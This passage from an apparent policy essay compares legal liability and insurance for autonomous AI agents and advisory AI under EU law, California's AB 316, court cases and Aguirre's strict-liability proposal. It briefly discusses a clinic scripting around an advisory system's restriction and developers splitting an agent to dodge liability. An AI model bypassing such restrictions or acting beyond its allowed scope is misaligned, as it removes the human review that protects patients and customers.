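The victims in the last three cases would have to rely on contracts or other laws, and sellers often write the contracts. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the client. The directive therefore hardly changes λ for the invoice department.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over other harms by proving fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving agents, some during testing. Testing is a gap because a manufacturer can escape liability by proving it had not yet put the product on the market or into service. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*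 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving the proposal.

### How the directive treats advisers and guardrails

The maker of an AI adviser might argue that it sells information, which the directive does not count as a product. Under the previous law, the EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that harmful advice in a health column did not make a newspaper a defective product. But an AI adviser is software, and the directive expressly includes AI systems, so this argument may fail.

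The maker often can't avoid liability by blaming the user either. If a defective AI adviser recommends the wrong drug and a doctor prescribes it, the doctor's mistake does not reduce what the adviser's maker owes the patient. The maker can pay less only if the injured person was at fault, for example by ignoring a clear warning. A notice to "always check the answer" may not be enough, because a court must consider how people can be expected to use the product, including when they aren't concentrating.

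Before the question of blame comes up, the adviser's maker can make the better argument that a product designed for a doctor to check is safe enough for that purpose. The evidence that people approve things without reading them would weaken that argument.

When a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm or a guardrail is, a court must take into account any failure to prevent it. If LawZero sold a guardrail that let a dangerous action through, the victim could sue LawZero as well as the agent's maker. Free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, so giving the guardrail away might protect LawZero, but it would bring in no revenue.

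The directive also discourages companies from removing a system's restrictions, one of the workarounds that trouble regulators. A company that substantially modifies a product and puts it into service takes on the manufacturer's liability. A clinic that wrote a script to let an advisory system order treatment could therefore owe compensation as if it had built the agent, which gives it a reason to leave the restriction in place even if no inspector would ever find the script.

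Osorio's lawyers relied heavily on SawStop to show what Ryobi could have done. A European victim could likewise use an adviser as evidence of what is possible, but the existence of a safer product does not by itself make an agent defective. The victim would have to show that the agent itself was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

### California and the courts

California has taken a narrower approach. Under AB 316, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defense that the AI caused it autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Unions supported the bill, and the technology group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

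AB 316 does not create strict liability. Victims still have to prove their case, and defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly to blame. Arguing that someone else was partly to blame is more useful to makers of advisers, because a person always made the final decision. The law leaves them that argument and removes an excuse that only makers of agents had.

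In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and awarded the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees. The chatbot could only give information, so a company can be liable even for an AI that can't carry out tasks.

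In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claimed that Workday's hiring software had discriminated against him. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers that used the software. She reasoned that the software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, unlike a spreadsheet that only applies an employer's criteria. She did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, but on her reasoning, a seller that leaves the final choice to a person can still be responsible for its software's recommendation.

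In August 2025, a Miami jury more explicitly divided the blame for a crash involving a less autonomous product. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot, which requires supervision, had looked away to find his phone and killed a pedestrian. The jury found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla avoided two-thirds of the compensation because the driver was also at fault, but requiring human supervision did not protect the company from a very large award.

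These decisions are too few and too varied to establish a general rule. They suggest, though, that the seller of an adviser should expect to pay for some accidents, particularly if it knew users would be inattentive.

### What insurers will cover

Most companies have general liability insurance, and many policies covered AI unintentionally because they did not mention it. Insurers have begun to limit that cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI.

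Neither exclusion distinguishes an AI that advises from one that acts. A company that would lose its cover by using either has no insurance reason to choose the one that advises. It may avoid AI altogether, or it may use an agent and accept the uninsured risk.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that insurers were especially worried about a single fault affecting many customers. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 losses from the same mistake by an AI supplier.

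Other insurers have started to sell AI cover. In April 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays for certain losses if an AI performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched that July, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. Both businesses need to measure how often a system fails, so they could provide some of the safety information that buyers now lack.

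This new cover may help agents more than advisers. An insurer can test an agent on thousands of tasks and calculate a premium from the results. An adviser's accident rate also depends on which clerk uses it, how tired the clerk is and how many approvals the employer expects per hour. If the insurer can't observe these things, it may charge the adviser's buyer more to cover the uncertainty.

Robotaxi insurance claims support this. A study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo co-wrote the study with the insurer Swiss Re and chooses where its cars drive, but an insurer that believed even half of that reduction would charge less to cover a robotaxi than a car with a human driver.

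### Aguirre's proposal

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes strict liability for advanced AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable. AI without that combination would stay under ordinary law. The proposal would also make liability joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any of the responsible companies. If a small firm went bankrupt, the large developer behind it would still have to pay.

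Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is small, weak, narrow or passive, or by giving strong enough guarantees that it is safe, secure and controllable. The developer of a passive adviser could avoid it even if the adviser ran on a very capable model. Courts could also order a developer to stop training or running a system that endangers the public, which matters for harms that nobody could pay for afterwards.

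In the earlier hypothetical, an error does $1,000 of damage, four-fifths of it to outsiders. If sellers pass their liability on in the price, a strictly liable agent with a 1% error rate costs its buyer $10 per action in accidents. With an adviser, the buyer pays $10 per action for review, and 40% of errors still get through. If the adviser is also strictly liable, those remaining accidents bring the total to $14. If it is exempt and nobody has been negligent, the buyer bears only a fifth of the remaining damage and the total is $10.80, so the exemption saves the buyer $3.20 per action.

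The agent is still cheaper at a 1% error rate, but the exemption narrows the gap. It lowers the error rate at which the adviser becomes cheaper from 1.67% to about 1.09%. Between those two rates, buyers would choose the adviser even though the agent would cost less once the damage from both is counted. Aguirre could reasonably accept that inefficiency, because his main concern is loss of control, which ordinary accident rates don't capture. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely would see the exemption as a subsidy to a worse product.

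The boundary would also be hard to draw. A developer could split an agent into a passive model and a simple program that carries out the model's suggestions, then claim the exemption for the model. The law would have to treat the two as one system and hold whoever combined them liable. An agent with an approval setting is similarly hard to classify, because it is passive only until somebody changes the setting.

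### Whether liability favours restriction

A company can sometimes sell an autonomous system by offering to take responsibility for its mistakes. Mercedes said it would accept responsibility for crashes while its Drive Pilot system was driving as intended, whereas a driver using ordinary assistance remains responsible for supervising it. Similarly, a clerk who approves a mistaken payment recommended by an advisory AI may have to answer for it. If the seller of an autonomous agent promises to refund mistaken payments, the buyer saves the clerk's time and transfers the risk of those payments to the seller.

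Catalini and colleagues expect this kind of promise to become a major source of profit. Under what they call "Liability-as-a-Service", companies would sell outcomes that they are prepared to insure, and investors would value them by their ability to absorb rare, large losses. People would set the goals, machines would do the work, and people would check and underwrite the results. This would keep some human judgement in the process without requiring a person to approve each action.

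They also want liability law to make firms bear the cost of rare disasters, so that reckless companies can't undercut careful ones. Their prediction comes from an economic model, and insurers, judging by their exclusions, are not yet eager to cover everything an agent might do. But the reasoning is persuasive for ordinary losses. A seller with good accident records, a large balance sheet and a reliable guardrail can offer a guarantee that a small company selling advisers cannot.

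The size of a company's balance sheet matters as much as the safety of its product. If an agent maker and an adviser maker each face a 1% annual chance of a $500 million judgment, each has an expected cost of $5 million a year. But if the agent maker can pay the judgment from a month's revenue and the adviser maker would go bankrupt, customers have good reason to doubt the adviser maker's promises. Without an exemption like Aguirre's, strict liability could therefore drive out small makers of restricted-autonomy AI along with careless makers of agents.

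Restricted-autonomy AI has its best chance where insurers will cover AI that advises but not AI that acts on its own. A hospital might accept a slower system if it could not get malpractice insurance for an autonomous one. That advantage would last until autonomous systems had a long enough record for insurers to set a premium. For catastrophic risks, that record may never exist. If legislators required $10 billion of cover for highly autonomous AI and no insurer would sell it, the requirement would act as a ban, and restricted-autonomy AI would survive because its competitors could not legally operate.
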